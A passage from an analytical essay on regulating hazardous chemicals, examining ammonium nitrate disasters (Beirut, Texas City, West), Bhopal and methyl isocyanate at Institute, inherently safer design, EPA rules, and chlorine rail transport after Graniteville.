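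The same politics delayed the criminal investigation. The first judge charged the caretaker prime minister and three former ministers in December 2020, and Lebanon's highest court removed the judge two months later. His successor, Tarek Bitar, faced dozens of lawsuits and could resume work only in 2025, after a change of government. In March 2026, Arab News reported that he had finished his investigation (*Lebanon judge completes investigation into port blast*, 2026). Bitar accused 70 people in his report, a judicial official told Reuters (Al-Monitor, 2026). He received the prosecutor's opinion in September (Libnanews, *Port de Beyrouth : le dossier revient chez Tarek Bitar*, 2026). On 4 November he charged a former army chief of staff and three retired generals (Naharnet, *Bitar interrogates army member as new defendant in port case*, 2026).

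Naharnet's *Abboud stresses port blast indictment before year's end* (2026) reports that the head of Lebanon's Higher Judicial Council has promised an indictment before the end of 2026. But Bitar still has to summon about 40 defendants, and MTV Lebanon expects that this could delay the indictment until early 2027. More than six years after the explosion, no court has punished anyone, so officials have little reason to treat the next abandoned cargo differently.

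### Texas City and West

The American disasters are harder to blame on a dysfunctional state. On 16 April 1947 a cargo of ammonium nitrate caught fire aboard the Grandcamp in the port of Texas City. The ship exploded and set fire to a second ship, which also exploded. The fire-safety specialist Vytenis Babrauskas puts the number of dead at 552 in *Explosions of ammonium nitrate fertilizer in storage or transportation are preventable accidents* (2016), while the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives 581. The US Coast Guard asked the National Research Council for advice on new safety rules, and manufacturers made the grains less prone to burning. The federal government concluded in 1947 that the most common hazard was fire in combustible containers or other nearby material.

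In April 2013, a fertiliser dealer in the small town of West, Texas, was keeping 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wood-framed building with no sprinklers or fire alarm. On 17 April, somebody saw smoke and called the fire brigade. About twenty minutes later the building exploded, killing 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters, and injuring about 260. The explosion also destroyed a nursing home.

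Officials in Beirut ignored rules and orders, but West had hardly any. The town had no fire code, because Texas does not allow thinly populated areas to adopt one. A federal safety inspector had visited in 1985 and recorded only minor violations unrelated to the storage building. Employees later testified that they would have met any building requirement imposed on them. Babrauskas argues that following the main national code would not have prevented the explosion.

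Adding a missing rule should be easier than reforming a corrupt port, but Americans had known since 1947 that wooden containers were dangerous. The changes made after the explosion in West were also weak. In 2014 the fertiliser industry's trade body issued guidelines that still accepted wooden bins if they had a protective coating, and even that was only a recommendation. The same year, another fertiliser warehouse, in Athens, Texas, burned down but did not explode.

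### Uncontrolled fire and uneven care

One argument against banning ammonium nitrate is that most of it never explodes. Turkey alone used about two million tonnes a year of ammonium nitrate and a diluted form of it, according to *Turkey's nitrate ban sends shockwaves across fertilizer market* (Thapliyal, 2016). The United States has more than 1,300 storage sites. Fire Engineering's *Ammonium Nitrate Explosions* lists 35 major incidents worldwide since the start of the twentieth century, or roughly one every three or four years. Seven of them killed more than 100 people. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) publishes the usual defence of the fertiliser, that it is stable when properly produced, handled and stored.

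Babrauskas has the best evidence that proper storage would be enough to prevent explosions. He listed 58 fires involving stored or transported ammonium nitrate between 1920 and 2014, of which 17 ended in explosions. Every explosion followed an uncontrolled fire. He recommends ordinary precautions for warehouses: bins and buildings that cannot burn, an alarm connected to a monitoring station, sprinklers, and floors without pits or drains. He drew the same lesson from Beirut in Fire Engineering's *Ammonium Nitrate*. His list of fires leaves out factory accidents and those that involved other explosives, such as the one in Toulouse in 2001, so fire does not explain every ammonium nitrate disaster.

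But the list suggests that well-governed places have these accidents too. The 17 explosions were in nine countries and on a ship in the Red Sea, and six of them were in the United States. Ten were on roads or railways, where good warehouses make no difference. Babrauskas says it is generally impossible to keep fuel for a fire away from ammonium nitrate on a truck, so he thinks the fertiliser itself has to change.

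The list has nine fires but no explosions in the United States between 1973 and 2013. The lack of explosions does not show good management, because the main safeguard is keeping fire away from the fertiliser, and it kept failing. Nearly a third of the fires on the whole list ended in an explosion, though the true share is probably lower, since people are less likely to report a small fire that they quickly put out.

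Some causes of these failures would exist under almost any government. Farm suppliers store the fertiliser at many small rural sites, and their staff generally know about crops rather than fires. Explosions are so rare that a dealer can go a whole career without seeing one, so there seems little reason to replace an existing wooden shed. American manufacturers could have refused to supply unsafe storage sites, as some other chemical companies do, but they chose not to inspect their customers' buildings.

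The rules for storing ammonium nitrate can be complicated even when the precautions are simple. The 2013 edition of the main American code for hazardous materials was 214 pages long and did not forbid wooden bins. An insurance company covered most of the important precautions in 12 pages, but could only recommend them. In 2012, Western Australia's government likewise recommended, but did not require, that operators use buildings and bins that could not burn.

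Predictable carelessness matters because it puts other people at risk. If 99 per cent of the American sites followed every rule, about 13 would not, and their neighbours would probably not know. The residents of West at least lived among farmers who used the fertiliser, but the people of Beirut had no use for the cargo, and almost none of them knew it was there. A shipper cannot answer them by saying that the material is safe when handled carefully, because they had no say in who handled it.

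The neighbours' lack of consent is a strong reason to require safe distances, public disclosure and perhaps liability for dangerous cargo, although liability would have been hard to enforce in the case of the Rhosus because the ship's ownership is still in dispute. It does not settle the case for a ban, since people who live near a fuel depot have rarely agreed to it either. It also means that rules should not assume the care of a typical operator, because the least careful operators cause most of the danger, and a rule that works only when they obey it leaves their neighbours unprotected.

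### Bans to prevent accidents

Babrauskas concludes from his finding about fire that manufacturers should stop making undiluted ammonium nitrate fertiliser. People often cite the same finding for the weaker conclusion that the fertiliser should be kept but stored better. The main substitute is calcium ammonium nitrate, which is about one fifth powdered limestone, feeds a fire less and is much harder to explode. This is an example of inherently safer design, which removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding safeguards around it. According to Babrauskas, farmers in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Northern Ireland use this or other safer products and none of the undiluted kind.

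None of the 17 explosions on his list happened in those places. France, Spain, Romania and Bulgaria had five between them. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an effect, because explosions are rare everywhere and the comparison does not adjust for how much fertiliser each country used or when it changed products.

A farmer using the diluted product has to spread a quarter more of it by weight to apply the same amount of ammonium nitrate, and has to pay to transport the limestone. CAS, a chemical information service, concludes that no alternative yet matches ammonium nitrate's combination of high nitrogen content, low price and stability, and that careful handling is therefore the best protection for now. Babrauskas replies in effect that farmers in several countries already manage without ammonium nitrate. He is more persuasive on this point, because premise 4 of the argument is about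 whether the loss is acceptable, and a substitute can be acceptable even if it is slightly worse.

A substitute needs testing under the conditions in which people will use it. Before 1920 the German company BASF considered undiluted ammonium nitrate too dangerous to sell as fertiliser, so it made a mixture at its Oppau works instead. In 1921 the mixture exploded when workers used dynamite to loosen a hardened heap, and 561 people died.

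A ban on every use of ammonium nitrate would be harder to justify. IChemE credits it with saving many lives by replacing more sensitive explosives in mines and quarries. A total ban could bring those explosives back, and premise 5 rules out creating a worse danger of that kind. The accident record is therefore good evidence for replacing undiluted ammonium nitrate on farms, but much weaker evidence for banning the compound entirely.

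### Bans to prevent misuse

Governments have also restricted the fertiliser because people make bombs from it. Preventing this is a different problem from preventing warehouse fires, because bombers try to get round safety measures. A product can therefore be safe enough to store and still concern the police.

Turkey shows how far the two aims can diverge. After two bombings in June 2016 killed 17 people, its government suspended sales of ammonium nitrate, potassium nitrate and calcium ammonium nitrate, the last of which other countries had adopted for safety. The fertiliser had been on sale at 9,700 places, according to Farmtario's *Turkey bans ammonium nitrate sales after bomb attacks*. The government had tried milder controls first, and Daily Sabah's *Turkey bans sale of fertilizers containing ammonium nitrate after PKK terror attacks* (2016) mentions compulsory tracking chips on packages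 and a register of buyers. With the ban, the government gave up on safeguards, though these were against theft and deception, not fire.

Suppliers complained that nobody had consulted them and that the ban on the diluted product made no sense. One Turkish producer, Bagfas, had just spent $150 million expanding a nitrate plant. Traders told Thapliyal that farmers might switch to urea, another nitrogen fertiliser. A producer told The Irish Times (*Turkey cracks down on agricultural supplies over terror fears*) that exports could continue.

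In the same article James Bevan, of the arms-tracing group Conflict Armament Research, predicted that the ban would disrupt bomb-making by Isis in Iraq, because his investigators had repeatedly found Turkish fertiliser there. His forecast was reasonable, but he made it within months of the ban, and it does not show how many attacks the ban prevented. The expected switch to urea also does not show what farmers lost.

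In November 2016 Turkey's prime minister said that the country would gradually stop producing fertilisers of this kind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *PM*. Feed Planet's *Import duties on fertilizers cut to zero in Türkiye* (2026) reported that in April 2026, with world prices rising, the government cut import duties on ammonium nitrate and its diluted form to zero to protect supplies. Turkey's later policy therefore does not look like a steady retreat from the fertiliser.

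The European Union chose a narrower restriction. Since February 2021, its Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the public from buying or possessing ammonium nitrate above a set strength. Farmers and other professionals can still buy it, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The rule has little effect on farmers, but it also does almost nothing to prevent accidents, because dealers may store as much of the fertiliser as before.

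Ireland's ban is harder to classify. Babrauskas attributes the Irish preference for safer products to how those products behave in fires, while The Irish Times attributes the ban to IRA bombs. Both motives may have played a part. But Ireland cannot be cited as proof that accidents can justify a ban until it is clear which motive persuaded the government.

None of these restrictions would necessarily have prevented the Beirut explosion. Lebanese law already required army approval to import ammonium nitrate of that strength, and the cargo was officially only in transit. The same customs officers, port managers and generals would have had to enforce a Lebanese ban. A restriction at the factory in Georgia would not have depended on them, but it would also have applied to buyers who store the fertiliser well, and they would have had to pay for a substitute because of storage failures elsewhere.

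## Methyl isocyanate and hazards that can be designed out

Farmers and miners use ammonium nitrate itself, so giving it up means finding another fertilizer or explosive. Methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid, was instead used almost entirely as an intermediate, a substance that chemists make only to turn it into something else. Manufacturers used it to make carbamate pesticides such as carbaryl (sold as Sevin) and aldicarb (sold as Temik).

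Premise 4 of the argument from failed governance is that the loss from going without a technology is acceptable. For a chemical intermediate, that loss may be very small, because manufacturers may be able to make the same product by another route or use up the intermediate as fast as they make it.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made carbaryl at a plant in Bhopal, central India, with crowded settlements just outside the fence. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into an underground tank that held about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC). Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while others blamed the washing of nearby pipes. MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water, so the liquid boiled, the pressure rose, and most of the contents escaped over the city.

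The plant had several safeguards against this, and all of them failed. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cold. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. The flare tower for burning off gas was out of service because workers had removed a corroded section of pipe. Even in working order, the scrubber and the flare could not have handled a release of that size.

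Counting safeguards can make a plant look safer than it is. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) explains the usual calculation. If a plant has three layers of protection, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a trillion. At Bhopal the failures were not independent, because the same management was responsible for every layer. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that a plant is so badly run that each layer is out of action half the time, the chance that all three fail is at least 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800.

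Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The National Research Council gives more than 3,000 immediate deaths, and the state government eventually confirmed 3,787. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and about 15,000 more over the following twenty years. In the first days, people burned or buried many bodies before anyone recorded them, and nobody had a full list of who lived in the shanty towns beside the plant. Later deaths are even harder to count. The gas damaged people's lungs, but a doctor often cannot tell whether it caused a particular death from lung disease ten years later.

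### What you don't have, can't leak

Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, warned against large stocks of dangerous chemicals seven years before Bhopal, in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people in 1974, and much of the industry had responded by improving its safety systems. Kletz wanted engineers to ask first whether they needed so much flammable or toxic material. He later said that storing methyl isocyanate at Bhopal had been convenient but not essential.

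Storing MIC was convenient because it let each unit at Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, keep its own schedule. The MIC unit ran best without interruption for most of the year, but some of the pesticide units needed MIC for only four or five months. One of them also stopped for a few days every two weeks so that workers could clean the reactor.

Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design, and engineers now group its methods under four headings. They can minimise the amount of dangerous material they keep and use. They can substitute something less hazardous, such as water for a flammable solvent. They can moderate the conditions, for example by diluting a chemical, mixing limestone into ammonium nitrate, or running a reaction at a lower temperature. And they can simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make a mistake.

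Other kinds of protection leave the hazard in place and control it. A wall around a tank contains a spill without anyone doing anything, but a sprinkler has to switch on, and an operator has to remember to close a valve. The National Research Council considers inherent and passive measures generally the most reliable. Inherent measures can also limit the worst possible accident. A plant with only a few kilograms of MIC can't release 40 tons of it, even if the plant is badly managed.

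Inherently safer design is a strong reply to the argument from failed governance, because it can work even if premise 3 is true and safeguards keep failing. But it works only if the change is physical. A company that keeps its large tank and promises to leave it mostly empty has just added a rule that it might later ignore.

A process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, because a substitute can introduce others. The best time to remove a hazard is early, before a company has chosen its chemistry, built its plant and promised customers a product with particular properties. That is a reason to examine a new technology's hazards while it is still being designed, even if nobody intends to ban it.

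### The same chemical in West Virginia

The Institute plant had made MIC since 1966. After Bhopal, its owners added safety equipment but went on making and storing the chemical. By 2008, when the plant belonged to Bayer CropScience, the maximum stock had fallen from a peak of one million pounds to about 200,000. Most of this fall reflected lower production, which had dropped from more than 40 million pounds a year to about 10 million. The maximum stock still equaled about seven days' output, compared with roughly nine before.

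On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded while workers were restarting a unit that made another carbamate, methomyl, killing two employees. A tank containing 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet away, behind a steel shield. The shield held and no MIC escaped. But the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the vessel might have broken a vent pipe and released MIC if it had flown towards the tank and hit the top of the shield. The board's chairman told Congress that the explosion was "potentially a serious near miss". The board also found weaknesses in the plant's hazard analysis, its start-up procedures, the design of the shield and the official oversight of the site.

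In August 2009, as part of a $25 million investment, Bayer promised to cut its maximum stock of MIC by 80 per cent, to 40,000 pounds, and to stop storing it above ground. This minimisation was a large improvement, but 40,000 pounds is 20 tons, about half of what leaked at Bhopal. The National Research Council found no sign that Bayer had worked out why 40,000 pounds was better than 30,000 or 60,000. Reducing the stock can also add risk, because the units have to stop and start more often when the tank fills up or runs dry. Accidents are most likely during start-ups and shutdowns, and the 2008 explosion happened during a start-up.

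Bayer never used the smaller store. In August 2010 it agreed with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase out aldicarb, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making MIC in 2012. It still wanted to restart production for the last growing seasons. Local residents sued in February, and a judge temporarily blocked the restart. A court-appointed independent expert, the chemical engineer Sam Mannan, examined two ways MIC might escape and concluded that the risk was very low. Four days later, on 18 March, Bayer gave up on restarting because, after the delays, it could no longer count on being ready for the 2011 season.

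MIC production at Institute ended because one of its main products was leaving the market and the neighbours went to court, not because engineers found a better process. The neighbours had good reason to distrust Bayer. The judge found it "remarkable" that the company had been about to restart with many safety measures unfinished.

### Comparing the alternatives

After the explosion, Congress funded a National Research Council study of whether Bayer could have made its pesticides with less MIC or none. Bayer told the council's committee that it knew of 29 ways to make MIC and had evaluated four in detail. The table combines the company's ratings with the committee's comments on each process.

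| Process for making MIC | Running cost | Waste | Hazards | Obstacle at Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (Union Carbide) | Low | Medium | Phosgene, chlorine and a large stock of MIC | None |
| DuPont | Low | Medium, with cyanide | Carbon monoxide | Less pure MIC, and as a gas |
| Cyanate | High | High | Dimethyl sulfate, and leaks from many small reactors | Usually run on a much smaller scale |
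| Bayer's German process | High | Low | Phenol | An ingredient not readily available in the US |
| Enichem | High | Medium | Phenol | Tried at under 5 per cent of Institute's scale |

DuPont's process is the best evidence that Kletz was right about storage. The company had made methomyl at La Porte, Texas, with MIC shipped from Institute. When restrictions on transporting MIC followed the Bhopal disaster, DuPont developed a process that made MIC as a gas and fed it almost immediately into the pesticide reaction. La Porte stored no MIC and had only a few pounds in the equipment at any time. DuPont could have eliminated the stock earlier, but did so only when it could no longer rely on deliveries.

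At Institute the same process would have worked less well. Aldicarb needed very pure MIC, because impurities made the finished granules clump and shed poisonous dust, which would have endangered the people handling them. Purifying the gas would have meant storing some MIC again. The cyanate process would also have produced about 1.5 kilograms of solid waste for every kilogram of MIC. An earlier owner, Rhône-Poulenc, had considered giving each of the four pesticide lines its own small MIC generator, but rejected the idea partly because an accident could then have happened in four places instead of one.

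Union Carbide had also made carbaryl without MIC, from 1961 to 1977, by combining phosgene with 1-naphthol and then adding methylamine. It switched to MIC in 1978 because the older process corroded equipment, wasted more material and polluted more, while new federal laws were tightening pollution limits. The switch raised the yield from 86 to 92 per cent. It may also have lowered the total danger, depending on how much harm the pollution was doing and how likely a large leak was. Both methods used phosgene, a chemical weapon in the First World War, so returning to the older one would not have made the plant harmless.

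The National Research Council concluded that no option was best on every measure. That is true of most choices and does not show that the existing process was reasonable. The company's comparison rated most qualities only as high, medium or low. It left out the neighbours' main concerns, which were how much MIC each process would require on site and how likely a leak into the neighbourhood was. The committee found that neither Bayer nor the earlier owners had carried out a complete and systematic assessment of inherently safer options.

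The existing process also had advantages unrelated to safety. Its equipment was in place, and the EPA had already approved the pesticides made with it. A new process would have left different impurities in the product, so Bayer would have needed a new approval and might have missed a growing season. That could make any change uneconomic for a pesticide near the end of its commercial life, because there would be few years left to recover the cost.

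Removing one hazard did not make DuPont's La Porte plant safe either. In November 2014, a leak of another toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, killed four workers in the building where the company made its pesticide.

### When the hazard is what people want

Bhopal best supports the narrow conclusion that nobody should have kept tens of tons of MIC beside a crowded city, though it is often cited as a reason to do without dangerous chemistry. The record of its safeguards was about as bad as possible, but people could still have had carbaryl without that stock, since Union Carbide itself had made it without MIC only seven years earlier. Premise 4 is clearly true of the stock. Extending it to carbamate pesticides as a whole would take separate evidence about crops, food prices and the pesticides farmers would use instead, which the National Research Council did not try to collect.

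This solution works only when the hazard can be separated from the benefit. The toxicity of MIC to people did nothing for farmers, so engineers could reduce the danger without making the pesticide worse. Aldicarb is different, because farmers buy it to poison insects and worms, and it is also highly toxic to people. Bayer bound it to grains of gypsum as a safeguard against dust, but the aldicarb itself had to stay poisonous. A mining explosive likewise has to explode, and although many water works have replaced chlorine gas, the replacement still has to kill microbes.

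When the property that makes a product useful also makes it dangerous, engineers can still shrink the stock, dilute the product or look for something that harms its target more selectively. Beyond that, making the product safer makes it less useful, and people have to decide whether they need it enough to accept the hazard. Anyone who proposes to ban a technology should therefore first establish which part of it is dangerous. Redesign is probably the right remedy if the danger comes from an intermediate, a by-product or a large stock, but it will not avoid the choice between benefit and danger if the danger comes from the ability that makes the technology valuable.

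### US rules on safer technology

American law has never settled whether companies must look for safer processes. The federal workplace standard for hazardous chemical plants does not require them to, though New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California do. The EPA added a requirement to its accident-prevention rules in 2017, but most of that rule's key provisions never took effect, and the agency withdrew the requirement in 2019.

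A rule issued in March 2024 again requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most heavily regulated processes to examine safer technologies as part of their hazard analysis. Some must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable and put at least one protective measure in place. These are plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to make petrol ingredients, and plants with a recent reportable accident. Even for them the duty is modest, because the measure can be passive, such as a better shield around a tank whose contents stay the same. Plants must comply by 10 May 2027.

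On 12 March 2025, under a new administration, the agency announced that it was reconsidering the rule, according to the EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. In February 2026 it proposed dropping all these requirements for existing plants. Companies would have to evaluate safer technology only for newly built processes, but in every industry rather than just two. For existing plants, the agency would rely on enforcement against those with poor records.

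The proposal fits the engineering advice that hazards are easiest to remove early. It would not cover the plants that people already live beside, some of which will run for decades.

The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) argues mainly from cost. The safer-technology provisions would cost the plants that have to put measures in place about $209 million a year. Accidents at those plants caused an average of $278 million a year in measured harm between 2014 and 2023, so the provisions would have to prevent three quarters of that harm to pay for themselves. The agency knows of no evidence that they would. It adds that reportable accidents across the whole programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and that 72 per cent of the plants that would bear the cost had none from 2019 to 2023.

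These figures are a fair objection to the rule as a way of preventing ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one when it comes to disasters, because ten years without a Bhopal is little evidence of how likely one is. The National Research Council uses $5 million per death to illustrate how economists value lives. At that value, 3,000 deaths amount to $15 billion, and the provisions would be worth their cost if they prevented one such disaster every 72 years. Nobody knows whether they would prevent any, but a calculation based on a decade of smaller accidents leaves out that possibility.

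The record of these plants is also worse than the 72 per cent suggests. There were 662 of them in 2023, about 6 per cent of the plants in the programme, and they had 27 per cent of the accidents that caused harm off site. (Part of the difference is built in, since a recent accident is one of the ways in which a plant comes under the stricter rules.)

The EPA also argues that owners are in the best position to decide when to adopt safer technology. Owners know their plants best, but they do not bear all the losses from an accident. In an example from the National Research Council, a company faces a 3 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $50 million. Halving that chance is worth $750,000 a year to the company. If the same accident would also cost the neighbours $500 million, halving the chance is worth $8.25 million a year to the company and neighbours combined. A safer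 process that did this for $2 million a year would be well worth adopting overall, but the company would lose money on it. Liability can close this gap only if the company can pay and the victims can prove their losses.

The agency's other objection is that a new process can bring new hazards, and the Institute study supports this objection best. It is a good reason for the federal government not to prescribe a particular technology, but a weak reason to excuse companies from comparing the options, since they would discover the new hazards by making that comparison.

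The rollback was still a proposal in late September 2026, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a page by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes it. The lawsuits over the successive rules are mostly dormant, but the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) predicts that the final version of the rollback will bring more lawsuits. A company planning for May 2027 therefore has to prepare for a duty that the EPA is trying to remove.

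## Chlorine and the refusal to carry dangerous cargo

DuPont stopped relying on stored methyl isocyanate in Texas only after restrictions on transport made deliveries unreliable. Refusing to move a dangerous substance can therefore push its users towards something safer, but they may also keep getting it by a different route that passes other people. Both happened with chlorine, a poisonous gas that water treatment plants use to kill microbes and manufacturers use to make other chemicals. American railways carry it as a liquid under pressure, which turns to gas as it escapes.

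### Graniteville

At about 2:39 a.m. on 6 January 2005, a wrongly set switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, sent a Norfolk Southern freight train traveling at 47 miles an hour off the main line and into a parked train. Sixteen of its freight cars derailed, and the coupler of one car punctured a tank of chlorine. The CDC estimated that 11,500 gallons escaped. Nine people, including the train's engineer, died from inhaling the gas. About 554 people went to hospital with breathing problems, and some 5,400 had to leave their homes for several days, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192 With Standing Norfolk Southern Local*.

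The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that the crew of the parked train had used the switch the evening before and failed to set it back. They had arrived with 50 minutes to finish their work before reaching the legal limit on their working hours. The brakeman was sure "in his mind" that he had left everything in order, but not completely sure that he had reset the switch. The railway's rules already made him responsible for the switch.

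This was ordinary forgetfulness, which is harder to prevent than the negligence in Beirut. Federal regulators responded by ordering more training, forms and briefings, with fines of up to $27,000. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2005), the NTSB welcomed the briefings but doubted that the other measures would do much. Two days after Graniteville, a train belonging to another railway, BNSF, ran into a siding in California, less than three months after BNSF had adopted a similar rule. The board also feared that a heavy fine might tempt a worker who remembered his mistake to go back and fix it quietly instead of warning the dispatcher.

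The board wanted safeguards that would still work when somebody forgot, such as a flashing light on the switch, or trains slow enough to stop in time. Investigators looking for the switch's marker could not make it out until they were about 566 feet away, too close for a train at that speed to stop. The board had asked for a better speed rule after a similar accident in 1974, but regulators copied the old limit into new regulations ten years later. Stronger tanks could not fully solve the problem, because the punctured car was already among the strongest in service.

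The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Transportation of Hazardous Materials* (2009) describes new standards for tank cars. The railways calculated that these would cut the chance of a release in an accident by more than 70 per cent. Congress also ordered the large railways to install automatic train control, designed to stop a train from running through a wrongly set switch, by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying chlorine and other toxic gases. A new speed limit of 50 miles an hour would have made no difference at Graniteville. The railways' trade body says the accident rate per carload of hazardous cargo is now 80 per cent below its 2005 level.

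Premise 3 of the argument from failed governance is therefore weaker for chlorine trains than Graniteville alone suggests. Any crew can forget to reset a switch, but engineers knew how to make that mistake less dangerous, although they could not make a release impossible.

### The duty to carry

The railways could not respond to such accidents by refusing chlorine. They are common carriers, firms that offer an essential service to the public and must provide it "on a reasonable request". Truckers, airlines and shipping companies can generally turn hazardous cargo away. A railway may not even argue that a substance is too dangerous to move if the shipper has met federal rules for moving it. Railways tried to refuse spent nuclear fuel in the 1970s, but the federal courts ruled against them, according to the House Subcommittee on Railroads' *Current Issues In Rail Transportation of Hazardous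 Materials* (2006).

The railways objected that carrying a cargo they barely needed could ruin them. At a hearing recorded in the Surface Transportation Board's *Common Carrier Obligation of Railroads* (2008), Edward Hamberger of the Association of American Railroads testified that gases and liquids that are toxic to inhale made up about 100,000 of the industry's 32 million yearly carloads, or 0.3 per cent. Two of the largest railways, Norfolk Southern and CSX, had said they would stop carrying them if the law allowed. Hamberger also said that 99.996 per cent of all hazardous rail shipments had arrived safely in 2006. At that rate, about four of the 100,000 toxic carloads would not arrive safely. Most releases are small, but no railway could buy enough insurance to cover the worst ones.

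Richard Timmons, speaking for the small railways, warned that one serious release would probably bankrupt such a company and leave many of the victims without compensation. If he is right, a duty to carry dangerous cargo forces these companies to expose the public to harm they could not pay for.

The railways' proposed remedy changed. In June 2006 Hamberger asked Congress to reduce the railways' risks or let them decide what to carry, Progressive Railroading reported. By the 2008 hearing he was instead asking that shippers cover liability above $500 million or the railway's insurance, whichever was higher. The Association of American Railroads' *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?* now says the industry "has not asked" to be relieved of the duty, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 testimony.

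The body's better argument is that the law keeps freight rates too low to reflect the full danger, so shippers have too little reason to use less of a chemical or switch to a safer one. The House subcommittee's staff noted that hazardous cargo already carried some of the railways' highest mark-ups, but a high mark-up can still be too small to cover the cost of a rare disaster.

The Department of Transportation opposed any change to the duty. Its witness argued that rail was the safest way to move these poisons and that the duty kept rail available. If railways refused the cargo, some of it would go by truck. The duty also prevents a private company from imposing what may amount to a ban on the use of these chemicals by a town or factory that has no other practical supplier.

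In 2009, Union Pacific tested the limits of its duty to carry chlorine by declining to quote prices for new shipments to four destinations. The shipments would have traveled an average of 1,900 miles and passed through two cities that the government considered likely terrorist targets. When the Surface Transportation Board (2009) opened the case, it reported the company's argument that all four destinations had ample supplies within 300 miles. This was a much narrower request than an end to the duty, because the customers would still have had their chlorine.

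The board ruled against Union Pacific in June. *STB Decision on UP Petition* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2009) reports that the board found the company had not proved that the nearer supplies were adequate or that the shipments were unsafe. The company had taken chlorine to two of the destinations in the previous two years, and the Transportation Security Administration had told the board that such shipments could move without unnecessary risk. The ruling was reasonable on that evidence, but it allowed an avoidable 1,900-mile journey unless the carrier could show that it was avoidable.

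### The railways' call to stop production

In February 2008 Hamberger called on large chemical manufacturers to stop making any dangerous product for which the market already offered a safer substitute or technology (Association of American Railroads, 2008). If they refused, he wanted Congress to force them.

The railways had an obvious financial interest in this proposal. They would have given up a small part of their traffic and shed their largest liability, while chemical companies and their customers paid for the change. Hamberger openly listed the end of compulsory carriage among the benefits. The railways' interest is a reason to check his claims about substitutes, but not to dismiss them. His proposal was more careful than most calls for a ban because it applied only where a substitute was already on the market, and so it included premise 4, the acceptable loss.

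Much then depends on who judges the alternatives. At the July hearing, Francis Mulvey, the vice chairman of the Surface Transportation Board, said that most of these materials have few substitutes. Anhydrous ammonia and chlorine together make up about 80 per cent of the toxic carloads. The ammonia is 82 per cent nitrogen, while the liquid fertiliser that could replace it is 28 or 32 per cent. Farmers would need between two and a half and three times the weight to get the same nitrogen, so replacing ammonia would mean transporting more fertiliser.

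### Washington's ban

Washington, D.C., tried to keep dangerous shipments away from the Capitol without banning the chemicals themselves. On 1 February 2005, less than four weeks after the Graniteville crash, its council banned rail and truck shipments of explosives, flammable gases, poisonous gases and certain other materials within 2.2 miles of the Capitol. The council feared a terrorist attack. Carriers could get a permit only if they had no practical alternative route. The emergency ban was to last 90 days, and the council soon passed a longer one.

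CSX sued the day after the mayor signed the ban. Its lines from Florida to Boston and from Washington to the Midwest both crossed the zone. In April, District Judge Emmet Sullivan refused to block the ban. According to FreightWaves' *Judge refuses to block D.C. hazmat ban, CSX to appeal*, he reasoned that Congress lets local governments protect their citizens when the federal government has not done so.

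The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed him on 3 May. In *CSX Trans, Inc. v. Williams, Anthony A* (2005), the judges found that the ban probably conflicted with federal law, which requires rules on railway safety and security to be as uniform as practicable. The Department of Transportation already required carriers to write security plans covering the whole journey. It had considered restricting routes through particular cities and decided against it. The city argued that the plans were inadequate, but the judges held that it was up to the federal agencies to assess their quality.

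A city can still add stricter rules for an essentially local hazard, if they are compatible with federal rules and do not burden commerce unreasonably. The judges thought the ban failed on all three counts. They considered protecting the Capitol a national concern, and they worried that other places would pass similar bans. California's senate was considering a bill to keep such cargo at least three miles from the city hall of any city with more than 50,000 people. A few laws like that could have closed much of the rail network to chlorine, even though no one had decided that the country should stop using it.

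The ruling put the ban on hold but did not finally settle whether it was lawful. About a year later, the two sides were still arguing the case before Sullivan, according to an article on the website of BLET, the train drivers' union.

### Moving the danger to other towns

The appeals judges also concluded that the ban would "simply" shift the risk, "or at least some of this risk, to other jurisdictions". CSX estimated that its detours would add about two million miles a year to hazardous shipments, Progressive Railroading reported, and that complying would cost $2 million to $3 million a year. Both figures came from a company trying to defeat the ban. It is still plausible that detours would increase the risk, since longer journeys give trains more chances to derail, and the federal government made the same argument.

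Whether a detour makes people less safe overall depends on both its length and the number of people living along it. Suppose the direct route runs for 40 miles through countryside, with 100 people living near each mile of track, and for 10 miles through a city, with 5,000 per mile. That route passes 54,000 people. A 150-mile detour with 200 people per mile passes 30,000. If an accident is equally likely on every mile, the detour would have three times as many accidents but harm about 44 per cent fewer people. If 10 of the detour's miles ran through a similar city, it would pass 78,000 people, so it would both have more accidents and harm more people than the direct route.

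An attack differs from an accident because the attacker chooses the place. Moving chlorine away from the Capitol might have removed an unusually attractive target even if it made derailments more common elsewhere. Sullivan had given great weight to the devastation an attack there could cause. As the appeals court described the evidence, neither side compared how many people were at risk on each route, so the claim that the ban only moved the danger went beyond the evidence.

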